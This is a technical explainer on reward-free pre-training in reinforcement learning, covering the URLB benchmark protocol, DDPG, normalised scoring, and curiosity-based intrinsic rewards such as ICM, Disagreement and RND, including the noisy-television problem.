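# Reward-Free Pre-Training and Fast Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning

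## Reinforcement learning, rewards and learning without a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Reward is a number that the environment normally supplies, such as points in a video game or credit for forward speed in a simulated robot. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the agent first spends a long pre-training phase in the environment with no task and no reward from the environment, pursuing a reward that it computes from its own experience. It then receives a task and a short fine-tuning phase in which to practise it. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), made this arrangement into a standard test.

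The case for reward-free pre-training depends on two separate abilities. Before it has a task, the agent must gather experience that will be useful for unknown future tasks (exploration quality). Once it has a task, it must use that experience to reach a high score with limited practice (adaptation efficiency). The score after fine-tuning depends on both, so it is not obvious how to measure either one from that score.

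### A walker with four possible tasks

One example is the walker, a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Tassa, Doron and colleagues released it in the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a collection of physics simulations for testing learning algorithms. At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation, here 24 numbers that describe the orientation of the body, the height of the torso and the velocities of the joints. It responds with an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. The simulator then returns the next observation, together with a reward if there is a task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation, and learning means changing that rule. The record of each step, called a transition, contains the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation.

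The walker may later have to stand, walk, run or flip. The stand reward is high when the torso is upright and far enough off the ground. The walk and run tasks add a term for forward speed, with a higher target for running, and the flip task rewards angular momentum, according to the task descriptions in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026). In *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), which uses the same walker, the tasks share their physics and differ only in the reward function. This is the main reason to hope that pre-training will help, since how a bent knee responds to torque does not depend on whether the walker will later have to run or flip.

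An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would often do badly, since a walker may have to give up some balance before it can run. The agent therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. URLB sets it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. For evaluation, researchers add up the rewards without a discount. An episode in the Control Suite lasts 1,000 steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the score is between 0 and 1,000. Researchers use the word "return" for both the discounted and the undiscounted sum.

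### DDPG: a critic and an actor

URLB's agents learn with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DDPG estimates $Q(o,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ on observation $o$ and follows its policy from then on. If there are only a few possible actions, an agent with an accurate $Q$ can compare their values and take the best one, as in the Deep Q-Network, an earlier algorithm for Atari video games. The walker's actions are continuous, so the agent can't compare them all. Even allowing each of the six torques only three settings would give 729 combinations, and balance needs much finer control than that.

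DDPG avoids the search by training two networks. The critic, $Q_\phi$, predicts the return. The actor, $\pi_\theta$, maps an observation straight to six torques. The subscripts stand for the networks' weights. The critic learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,a_t,r_t,o_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(o_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,Q_{\bar\phi}(o_{t+1},\pi_\theta(o_{t+1}))\big)^2\Big].$$

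The return predicted at one step should equal the reward received plus the discounted return predicted for the next step. The difference is the Bellman error, and training reduces its average square over transitions from a store $\mathcal{D}$. For example, if the critic predicts a return of 60 for a walker in mid-stride, and the walker then earns a reward of 0.8 and reaches a posture with a predicted return of 62, the target is 0.8 + 0.99 × 62 = 62.18. The first prediction was 2.18 too low, so the update raises it slightly. Over many transitions, these updates carry information about a reward back to the postures that led to it.

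Both predictions in the formula come from the critic, so in a naive version each update also changes the values the critic is trained to match, and learning can diverge. To counter this, the formula uses $\bar\phi$, a slow copy of the critic's weights. In URLB, this copy moves 1 percent of the way toward the current weights at each update. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many environments without such slow copies.

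The actor learns by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o_t\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\phi(o_t,\pi_\theta(o_t))\big],$$

the return that the critic predicts for the actor's own choices. Because the critic is a differentiable function, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each torque would raise the predicted return, and the actor's weights shift that way. The actor never receives the reward itself. Everything it learns about a task passes through the critic, so an actor with a misleading critic will learn the wrong thing with great efficiency. A deterministic actor would also try only one action in each posture, and DDPG therefore adds random noise to its actions during training.

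The agent can also learn from camera images instead of the 24 numbers. URLB uses DrQ-v2 for this, a version of DDPG that Yarats, Fergus and colleagues presented in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021). A single frame does not show how fast a leg is moving, so the observation is a stack of three consecutive frames. An extra network, the encoder, turns the stack into a short vector for the actor and critic. DrQ-v2 also trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the target, because critics tend to overestimate.

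### The replay buffer

The store $\mathcal{D}$ in both formulas is the replay buffer. In URLB it holds up to a million transitions, and each update uses a random batch of 1,024 of them, or 256 when the agent learns from images. Successive transitions in a walk are nearly identical, and random sampling keeps the network from training on long runs of them. It also allows each transition to be used in many updates, which matters when experience is limited.

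DDPG can reuse old data because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from transitions that a different policy produced. For example, a transition from early in training, when the walker mostly fell over, records the new posture that followed when certain torques were applied in a certain posture. That record stays accurate however bad the early policy was, because physics determined the result. The critic's target also includes the return from the new posture onward, which the algorithm computes with the current actor, $\pi_\theta(o_{t+1})$, and not from the old policy's later actions.

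The argument is exact for one-step targets. URLB follows DrQ-v2 and sums three steps of reward before adding the critic's estimate, so the second and third rewards depend on actions chosen by an older policy. Yarats and colleagues don't correct for this because they found that leaving it uncorrected gives a good balance between performance and computation. Coverage is a bigger limit. A buffer full of falls contains no data about running, and the critic can only extrapolate to actions missing from the buffer.

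A stored transition can also be reused for a new task. Its two observations and action record how the environment responds, which does not depend on the task, so anyone who knows the new reward function can compute the reward for each transition in the buffer.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The reward in the walker's four tasks is extrinsic, meaning that the environment returns it and it measures how well the agent is doing what somebody wants. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience without being given a task, such as the error of its predictions or the novelty of a posture. The terms come from psychology. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a student who does mathematics homework out of interest, which is intrinsic motivation, and a classmate who does it for the grade, which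 is extrinsic motivation.

DDPG's critic formula works the same whether the reward $r_t$ is intrinsic or comes from a task. But most intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns, while a task's reward function stays fixed. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* that a state stops being interesting once the agent has visited it and trained on it. The same transition can therefore earn a large reward early in pre-training and almost none later, so the critic has to track a quantity that keeps changing.

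### Why one reward makes a narrow agent

An agent trained only to run learns a critic that predicts only how well it will run, and an actor trained to maximize those predictions. As the policy improves, the replay buffer also fills with forward running, and backward steps and somersaults become rare.

Sekar and colleagues tested how much such an agent can transfer, using the cheetah, another planar two-legged body from the Control Suite. Dreamer collected its data while learning to run forward. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to, and trains its policy on sequences that the model imagines. Plan2Explore also trained its policy in a learned world model, but it explored without any task. The researchers then supplied reward functions for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward, and trained new policies inside each agent's world model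 without further practice in the environment. Dreamer did well at running forward, but on the other three tasks it did about as well as an agent whose data came from random actions, failing even at running backward. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

A world model, unlike a critic, is not tied to one reward, so the runner's problem was a lack of data about the other ways its body could move. The comparison covers only zero-shot performance, meaning performance with no practice on the new task. It does not measure how fast the runner would have learned to run backward with practice, which is what fine-tuning tests.

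### The analogy with language and vision, and where it strains

Language and vision researchers had already made their models less narrow by pre-training them without human labels. A language model first learns to predict text, and then needs few examples to learn a specific task. Vision models pre-trained on unlabelled images need far fewer labels for classification or object detection. Laskin and colleagues cite these results as the reason to expect something similar in reinforcement learning. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) had based an experimental method on this analogy in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*. Vision researchers delete the labels from a dataset for pre-training, then restore a fraction of them for the test. Hansen and colleagues proposed doing the same with the rewards of an existing benchmark.

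The match is imperfect because a vision model only has to learn a representation, a useful summary of its input, while an agent also has to learn behaviour. The walker can have a perfect summary of its posture and still fall over. Laskin and colleagues use this difference to separate the two problems. The 24 numbers are already close to an ideal representation, so pre-training on them mainly tests how well the agent learns behaviour, while pre-training on images tests both.

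Pre-training an agent also differs from pre-training a language model in where the data comes from. A text corpus exists before the language model does, and its contents do not depend on how training goes, whereas an agent has to collect its own data. A walker that never learns to stay upright during pre-training will mostly collect data about lying on the floor. The agent learns poor behaviour from poor data and then collects more poor data, so the intrinsic reward has to break this cycle.

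Pre-training on data from another domain does not obviously help. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) gave agents a representation pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found no gain over training from scratch on control tasks. They believe this is because photographs are too unlike the images of a simulated robot.

The analogy also depends on reward-free experience being easy to collect, as unlabelled text is. Hansen and colleagues explicitly assume that interaction needs to be limited only once rewards appear, and that the agent can act without limit before then. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical robot, hours of aimless movement use nearly as many resources as hours of practice.

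### From curious robots to the first pre-training tests

The idea of an agent that seeks out what it cannot yet predict goes back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Developmental robotics, which studies how robots might acquire abilities step by step as children do, developed the idea further. According to *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner proposed in 2007 that curiosity could be a drive to maximise learning progress, meaning improvement in prediction. The difference between seeking improvement and seeking prediction errors matters in practice because a source of pure noise produces large errors forever but no improvement.

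The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, introduced by Pathak and colleagues in 2017, brought curiosity to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. It rewards an agent for errors in predicting what comes next. In results that Hansen and colleagues compiled for 47 Atari games, one version of this agent, which never received the game score as a reward, beat random play in 34 games and reached human level in 5. These results measure how well the agent scores while exploring, so they don't show whether the experience would help with a later task.

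Three works then tested that. VISR, by Hansen and colleagues, learns a family of behaviours along with features of the environment, and assumes that any task's reward is roughly a weighted sum of those features. When rewards appear, a linear regression finds the weights, which select the behaviour. Plan2Explore explores where an ensemble of predictors disagrees, and trains a task policy inside its world model. APT, by Liu and Abbeel, rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has seen, then continues training the same networks on the task. All three reported clear gains, but their tests had little in common.

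| | VISR (Hansen and colleagues) | Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues) | APT (Liu and Abbeel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 57 Atari games | 20 Control Suite tasks, from images | Atari games; Control Suite bodies, with some new sparse-reward tasks |
| Reward-free phase | 250 million steps | 1,000 episodes (few-shot test) | 250 million steps (Atari); 5 million (Control Suite) |
| Access to reward | 100,000 steps | The reward function alone, or 100 to 150 episodes | 100,000 steps (Atari); a short phase (Control Suite) |
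| Use of the reward | Regression selects a behaviour | New policy trained in the world model | Further training of the same networks |
| Underlying learner | n-step Q-learning | Dreamer | DrQ |

Scores are hard to interpret even when two methods are tested under the same conditions. VISR and APT have the same Atari budgets. On a subset of 26 games, Liu and Abbeel report a median score of 47.5 for APT, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human expert. VISR's median is around 10. But DrQ, the learner APT uses, reaches 26.8 from random weights with the same 100,000 steps and no pre-training. A large part of APT's lead over VISR could therefore come from the learner rather than from how APT explores, or from training the networks further where VISR only fits a regression. The ranking also depends on the statistic, since VISR has a higher mean score than DrQ. The comparison between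 APT and DrQ is much cleaner because they differ in little besides pre-training, and it shows that pre-training helped.

Laskin and colleagues found the same difficulty across the field. The original curiosity agent and APT used different optimisation algorithms, and even when two methods share an algorithm, small differences in code can cause large differences in performance unrelated to the pre-training method. To address this in URLB, they rebuilt eight methods on one shared DDPG implementation and changed only the intrinsic reward between them.

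## The two phases of the protocol, step by step

In URLB, an agent explores with one simulated body for up to 2 million steps without reward, and then practises each task for 100,000 steps with reward. *The Laplacian Keyboard* gives the general form as M steps without a reward function, then N steps on a task, with N much smaller than M. In URLB, N is a twentieth of M. A walker's episodes last 1,000 steps, so it gets up to 2,000 episodes to explore and 100 to practise each task. Researchers still use URLB's step budgets, for example in *SEMDICE* (2025), which presents a newer exploration method.

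### Pre-training

The agent begins with an empty replay buffer and with random weights in its encoder $f_\xi$, actor $\pi_\theta$ and critic $Q_\phi$. It then repeats the following loop:

1. The encoder processes the observation, the actor proposes an action, and the agent adds random noise: $a_t=\pi_\theta(f_\xi(o_t))+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.2, on a scale where torques run from −1 to 1.
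2. The simulator returns the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, and no reward.
3. The agent stores $(o_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$ in the buffer.
4. At every second step, the agent draws a random batch from the buffer, computes an intrinsic reward for each transition in it, and updates its networks with the DDPG formulas.

The agent stores each transition without a reward and computes the intrinsic reward only when it draws the transition for an update, so the reward stays up to date as postures become familiar.

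The researchers save a snapshot of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. They fine-tune from each snapshot to see how the final score depends on the length of pre-training. Longer pre-training often did not help, though Laskin and colleagues had expected it to.

During pre-training, the agent has no information about the tasks that will follow. In *The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB)*, rll-research's instructions for the benchmark's code, the pre-training command specifies only a method and a body, such as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and the walker. The fine-tuning command then specifies the task and the snapshot to start from, so one pre-training run serves all four walker tasks.

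### Fine-tuning

For each task, the researchers copy the snapshot's weights into the agent and empty the replay buffer:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta_{\text{PT}},\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi_{\text{PT}},\qquad \xi\leftarrow\xi_{\text{PT}},\qquad \mathcal{D}\leftarrow\varnothing$$

The agent then runs the same loop for 100,000 steps, except that the simulator now returns an extrinsic reward with each observation. The agent stores that reward with the transition, and the updates use it in place of the intrinsic one. After the last step, the researchers measure the agent's return on the task. They restore the same snapshot before the next task, so the walker can't use what it learned while practising standing when it learns to run.

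Emptying the buffer means the agent can't learn the task from the up to 2 million transitions it gathered, so anything it gained from exploring has to be in its weights. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) reports experiments that sampled 50 trajectories from each of several snapshots of agents exploring a simulated room. Several methods reached diverse states over the course of training, but their individual policies often stayed within a small part of the room. Such an agent may have collected an excellent dataset and still start fine-tuning with a narrow policy.

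Reusing the weights also has a drawback, because the critic starts fine-tuning with predictions of intrinsic reward, which has been replaced by task reward.

Methods that learn skills must also choose a skill for the new task, because their actor takes a skill vector as an extra input. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how URLB handles this. The agent spends the first 4,000 of its 100,000 steps (four episodes for the walker) collecting rewards and choosing a skill. It then keeps that skill fixed and trains its actor and critic for the remaining 96,000 steps.

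### Three bodies and twelve tasks

Laskin and colleagues built URLB on the DeepMind Control Suite because researchers already knew it well, its bodies work with both joint readings and images, and its tasks range from feasible to hard. They chose three bodies with four tasks each, which the table lists from easiest to hardest body. The last column gives the returns of expert agents that each trained on a single task from images for 2 million steps. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) reproduces these returns from URLB.

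| Body | What it is | Tasks, with the expert's return |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Two legs, moving in a vertical plane | Stand 984, walk 971, flip 799, run 796 |
| Quadruped | Four legs, moving in three dimensions | Stand 920, walk 866, jump 888, run 888 |
| Jaco arm | Robot arm with six joints and a three-finger gripper | Reach bottom left 193, bottom right 203, top left 191, top right 223 |

The walker and the quadruped both have to learn to balance and move, but the quadruped has twice as many controls, with three actuators on each leg for a total of 12, and an observation of 58 numbers (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020). *dm_control* lists standing, walking and running as tasks for the walker, and walking, running, crossing rough terrain and fetching a ball for the quadruped. URLB drops the terrain and ball tasks, and adds a flip for the walker and standing and jumping for the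 quadruped.

The Jaco arm has to move its gripper to a target without locking its joints, but it doesn't need to balance. Arm episodes in *dm_control* end after 10 seconds, which is probably much of the reason even an expert's return is only around 200.

The arm also earns reward less often than the other two bodies. Nearly every movement of the walker changes its reward a little, which gives the critic something to learn from at once. The Jaco tasks have sparse rewards. The arm earns reward only in a small region around the target, so the agent has to find that region before it can learn to go there. To measure how much this search holds agents back, Rajeswar and colleagues broke URLB's rules by letting some agents train a predictor of the task's reward during pre-training, without letting it influence how they explored. This made no significant difference on the walker and quadruped but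 gave an advantage on the arm, so having to learn what the task is holds an agent back more on the arm. For this test they kept the arm's target in one place, which URLB does not.

For each body, the physics stays the same from pre-training to fine-tuning. Rajeswar and colleagues point out that this is rarely true of real robots, since a motor may wear or a sensor may lag. URLB measures how well an agent adapts to a new reward in a world it has already explored. Measuring how well it adapts to a change in that world would require a different test.

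### Joint readings and camera images

Laskin and colleagues run every method on every task twice. One run uses joint readings, to isolate the learning of behaviour, and the other uses camera images, from which the agent must also learn a representation.

In the first step of the loop, the encoder by default passes joint readings on unchanged. With images, the encoder is a convolutional network, a type suited to pictures, and it has to learn which pixels matter. Most intrinsic rewards also depend on the encoder, because the agent usually computes novelty or prediction error from the encoder's short vector rather than from raw pixels. With a poor encoder, the actor can't tell two postures apart, and the agent may treat a new posture as one it already knows.

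Learning from images is harder than learning from joint readings. After 100,000 steps on the walk task, the from-scratch baseline, which starts from random weights, scores 748 with joint readings and 141 with images. Pre-training therefore has much less room to help with joint readings.

But the gap between 748 and 141 reflects more than the difficulty of learning from images. With images, URLB's agents repeat each action for two simulator steps, and the budgets count simulator steps, which the paper also calls frames. An agent that learns from images therefore makes only 50,000 decisions during fine-tuning, half as many as one that learns from joint readings. The image-based agent also uses DrQ-v2, while the other uses plain DDPG. Comparing methods is therefore safer within one kind of observation than across the two.

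### Changing only the intrinsic reward

The methods in earlier comparisons differed in both their learning algorithms and how they explored. The original curiosity agent used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh data, while APT used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy relative of DDPG. Laskin and colleagues needed one learner for all eight methods. Most methods rely on off-policy learning, and some can't train without it, which ruled out PPO. They chose DDPG over SAC because SAC's policies tend to lose their randomness and DrQ-v2 had shown DDPG to be more robust on Control Suite tasks.

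All eight methods use the same actor and critic architecture, optimiser (Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0001), discount and budgets. Each method runs with ten random seeds, which give different starting weights and noise. With two kinds of observation, twelve tasks, eight methods, ten seeds and four snapshots, there are 7,680 fine-tuning results.

Differences between environments can also confound a comparison. In OpenAI Gym, an earlier collection of control tasks, an episode ends when the body loses its balance. URLB's episodes have a fixed length, so a walker that falls in the first second stays on the floor for the rest of the episode unless it gets up.

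Ending the episode at a fall gives an agent a hint about the task. It sees little except upright postures, and if its reward is positive, it earns more by staying up. In the CIC paper, Laskin and colleagues tested this with a one-legged hopper. They compared ICM, DIAYN (a method that learns distinguishable skills) and an agent that received a constant reward of 1 at every step. In Gym, where a fall ends the episode, DIAYN earned more task reward than ICM, but the constant-reward agent did best, even though it had no exploration method and only a reason not to fall. In the Control Suite's version, where episodes have a fixed length, the constant-reward agent and DIAYN both earned close to nothing. ICM did better, but the highest return was only about 3 out of a possible 1,000, so it had hardly learned to hop either. The experiment is strong evidence that DIAYN's success in Gym came partly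 from the way episodes ended.

URLB's methods differ mainly in their intrinsic reward, though Laskin and colleagues write that this is the only difference. Each method also has components of its own. Disagreement trains five predictors. ProtoRL, another of the eight methods, learns its representation by clustering observations, and APT needs an extra training objective to learn a vector in which distances are meaningful. The skill-based methods give the actor a different input and spend 4,000 steps choosing a skill. Laskin and colleagues also tuned each method's own settings with a grid search. URLB therefore compares whole exploration methods on a common learner, which is still much fairer than earlier comparisons.

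### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to average across tasks, because a return of 190 is close to the best an arm can do and very poor for a walker. URLB therefore divides by the expert's return:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{return after fine-tuning}}{\text{return of the expert on the same task}}$$

The expert uses the same learning algorithm, which is DDPG for joint readings or DrQ-v2 for images. It starts from random weights and trains on one task, with extrinsic reward, for 2 million steps.

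On the walk task from images, the expert earns 971. The from-scratch baseline earns 141 after its 100,000 steps, for a normalised score of 141/971, or about 15 percent. An agent that first spent 2 million steps exploring with Disagreement, which rewards transitions on which its five predictors differ, earns 424 after the same 100,000 steps. That is three times the baseline's return and a normalised score of 424/971, or about 44 percent. The standard errors over the ten seeds are 53 and 36 points of return, so the difference of 283 is too large to be noise.

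The pre-trained agent's score should be compared with the score from training from scratch, because zero on this scale means a return of zero, whereas zero on the Atari scale means random play. A pre-trained score of 44 percent is impressive if training from scratch reaches 15 percent, but it would show no benefit from pre-training if training from scratch reached 50 percent.

Normalising can also reverse the order of raw results. Disagreement's return on reaching to the top left with the arm is 127, which is lower than its return on walking. But the expert's return on the reaching task is 191, so Disagreement's URLB score is 66 percent, higher than its score on walking.

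Laskin and colleagues consider the benchmark solved when an agent matches the expert, scoring near 100 percent, within 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. This target is demanding because the expert has 20 times as many rewarded steps. They justify it on the grounds that the agent has unlimited access to the environment before it is given the task, although their own experiments stop at 2 million steps. None of their eight methods came close on most tasks, and the best scored between 40 and 70 percent.

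The choice of expert also affects the score, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if the experts are the same. Rajeswar and colleagues use a different learner, Dreamer, and divide their method's returns by those of a Dreamer expert. Their agent's return on the quadruped's walk task is 816, which is 86 percent of the Dreamer expert's 947 but would be 94 percent of the 866 that URLB's expert earns.

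### Settings that resemble URLB

Intrinsic rewards are also common as exploration bonuses. An agent with a bonus learns a known task from the sum of two rewards,

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{ext}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{int}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus has done its job if it leads the agent to the reward for that one task. URLB's agents never receive both rewards at once, and their exploration has to prepare them for four tasks that they know nothing about. A good bonus may therefore be a poor basis for pre-training, or the reverse.

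Auxiliary losses are a second related approach. The agent learns a task from extrinsic reward while also training its encoder on a side problem that needs no reward, such as matching two altered copies of the same image. Laskin and colleagues note that on many Control Suite tasks, these methods made learning from images as data-efficient as learning from joint readings. But the extrinsic reward still determines where the agent goes and what it learns to do, so the agent remains as specialised to its task as before.

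In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to find a good policy from a fixed dataset, without interacting with the environment. The two-phase protocol comes closest to this setting in *Exploratory Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (ExORL), which supplies datasets that unsupervised agents collected while trying to cover as much of the environment as possible. Earlier offline benchmarks mostly offered narrower data. ExORL keeps the contents of the replay buffer, which URLB discards.

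The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses the same names for both. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) cites URLB's protocol for its pre-training on ExORL, but every method there trains on data collected by a single exploration method, Random Network Distillation. Each method is then tested on 16 tasks across four bodies, without a fine-tuning phase like URLB's. Since all the methods learn from the same data, differences between their scores show how well they use data, not how well they would have explored.

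In meta-learning, an agent practises many tasks from a known family so that it can learn another member of the family quickly. The goal is fast adaptation, as in URLB, but the agent gets extrinsic rewards during the first phase, and somebody has to design the family of tasks. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) combines meta-learning with reward-free pre-training. Its agent pre-trains in small grid worlds by pursuing goals it sets for itself. The evaluation then covers four separate questions: how well the policy explores, how well it adapts with limited experience, whether it is a good starting point for fine-tuning with a larger budget, and whether it is a good starting point for meta-learning on curated tasks. URLB uses a single budget of 100,000 steps, so it addresses only one such question.

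### Why judge by fine-tuning?

Laskin and colleagues considered two other ways to judge pre-training. One was to measure the diversity of the data an agent collects. This would test exploration without involving a learner, but they found it hard to define a general measure of diversity. For example, the walker can lie on the floor and move its legs into thousands of different positions. A measure based on joint angles would count this as great variety, while one based on torso height would count it as almost none. Choosing between them requires knowing which differences will matter for later tasks, but the agent is supposed to explore without knowing the tasks.

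The other option was to give the agent a goal, such as a target posture, and test whether it gets there without further training. This works only for goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes the goal as an input, and most of the eight methods do not produce such agents. Some tasks are also hard to express as a single goal. Running, for example, is a repeating cycle of postures, so no one target posture describes it.

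Fine-tuning works with any method that produces an actor and a critic, whatever reward was used to train them. It was also the most common procedure in the field, and it resembles how researchers test pre-trained models in vision and language. These reasons, which are mostly about generality, explain why eight very different methods could share one benchmark, but they don't establish that the resulting score is a good measure of exploration. Laskin and colleagues write that dataset diversity is another way to evaluate pre-training, and that alternatives to their procedure would be interesting to investigate.

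## Intrinsic rewards: what the agent pursues before it has a task

The intrinsic reward largely determines where an agent goes during pre-training. Laskin and colleagues sort these rewards into three families. Knowledge-based methods reward transitions that the agent can't yet predict. Data-based methods reward observations unlike those in the replay buffer. Competence-based methods add a skill vector to the policy's input and reward behaviour that would let an observer infer the skill.

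In the formulas, the vector $z_t=f_\xi(o_t)$ is the encoder's output for the observation $o_t$ at step $t$. When the observations are joint readings, $z_t$ is usually the observation itself. The action is $a_t$, the skill vector is $w$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. All logarithms are natural.

### Prediction: ICM, Disagreement and RND

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) around a forward model $g$, a network that predicts the next vector from the current vector and the action. Up to a scaling factor, the reward is the squared error of that prediction:

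$$r_t^{\text{ICM}}=\lVert g(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

A walker that has bent its knee the same way thousands of times predicts the result well, so it gets almost no reward for doing it again. The first time it lands on one heel, it predicts the result poorly and gets a large reward.

Predicting raw pixels would work badly. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which no agent can predict pixel by pixel and which don't matter to it. ICM therefore trains its encoder with an inverse model, a network that predicts the action $a_t$ from $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$. The leaves don't help predict the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. In URLB this filter matters only for camera images.

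Disagreement, by Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, uses several forward models $g_1,\dots,g_N$ and rewards the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t^{\text{Dis}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g_i(z_t,a_t)-\bar g(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average prediction, and $N$ is 5 both in the original and in URLB. The models all learn to predict the next vector, but they start from different random weights, and in the original each trains on its own random sample of the data. They make different errors where they have no data, but their predictions converge once they have plenty. The idea comes from active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label and may pick those on which a committee of models disagrees.

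The formula does not contain $z_{t+1}$, so an agent can compute the reward for an action before taking it. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a robot arm by following the gradient of the reward directly, with no reinforcement learning. After 700 interactions, about 67 percent of the arm's actions touched an object in tests with new objects, compared with 17 percent for random actions and 1 percent for a curiosity policy trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The two trained policies used different optimisers as well as different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding disagreement instead of prediction error. URLB doesn't use this direct gradient method.

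Random Network Distillation (RND) does not predict the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a network $\tilde g$ with random weights, freeze it, and train a second network $g$ to reproduce its output on the observations the agent visits. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r_t^{\text{RND}}=\lVert g(z_t)-\tilde g(z_t)\rVert^2$$

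The frozen network's output means nothing in itself. It only has to be something that $g$ can match near its training data and not elsewhere. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained $g$ mostly on zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples grew. The method also explores well in practice. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents that never received the score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. (URLB's printed formula also feeds the action to both networks, but the architecture in its table of settings takes only the observation.)

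RND would stop rewarding novelty if $g$ learned to copy $\tilde g$ everywhere, including on observations the agent has never seen. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not go that far. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a serious drawback that the reward fades over long training as the predictor generalises, and adds that RND needs a suitable initialisation of the random network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to fix a separate problem, inconsistent bonuses, by drawing the target output from a normal distribution. Its convergence analysis of the bonus assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but a neural network tends to produce similar distributions for similar states.

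### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have seen too little similar data, the outcome may be random, the model may be too limited or lack information, or training may have failed to find a good model. Only a shortage of data is a reason to explore, but the agent can't tell from the prediction error alone what caused it.

The standard thought experiment is a television that shows random static. Suppose the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best a forward model can do is predict the average, 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every step, however long it trains. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore keep collecting reward forever by watching the screen. Five well-trained models would all predict 0.5, so the variance among their predictions, which Disagreement uses as its reward, would be zero. Sekar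 and colleagues rely on the same property in Plan2Explore, which uses disagreement between models to approximate how much the agent would learn from a transition.

A curious agent could also get stuck on something that isn't random, as it does on the television. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose motion follows ordinary physics but is too complicated for the model to learn.

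ICM's inverse model helps when the agent can't affect the screen, as with the leaves, but fails when the agent holds the remote control. A sudden change of picture is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to represent the picture for the inverse model to predict the action. The forward model therefore has to predict a picture that its inputs don't determine.

Pathak and colleagues tested Disagreement in two settings of this kind. In a one-step environment built from handwritten digits, an image of a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s even after training converged, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both. The second setting was a 3D maze with a goal, and some versions included a television that the agent could switch to random pictures. Disagreement and prediction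 error did about equally well without the television, and Disagreement did better with it. However, the prediction-error agent in the maze used random features, so this result doesn't directly test ICM's inverse model. For ICM's failure, the paper cites an earlier large-scale study of curiosity.

Burda and colleagues argue that RND avoids the noisy-television problem because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the observation, but Laskin and colleagues write in URLB's appendix that RND can suffer from it. Both can be right, depending on what the television shows. If it has ten channels, the predictor soon learns the frozen network's output for all ten pictures, and the reward vanishes even though the next channel is still unpredictable. But if it shows static, every frame is new, and the reward lasts until the predictor generalises to static as a whole.

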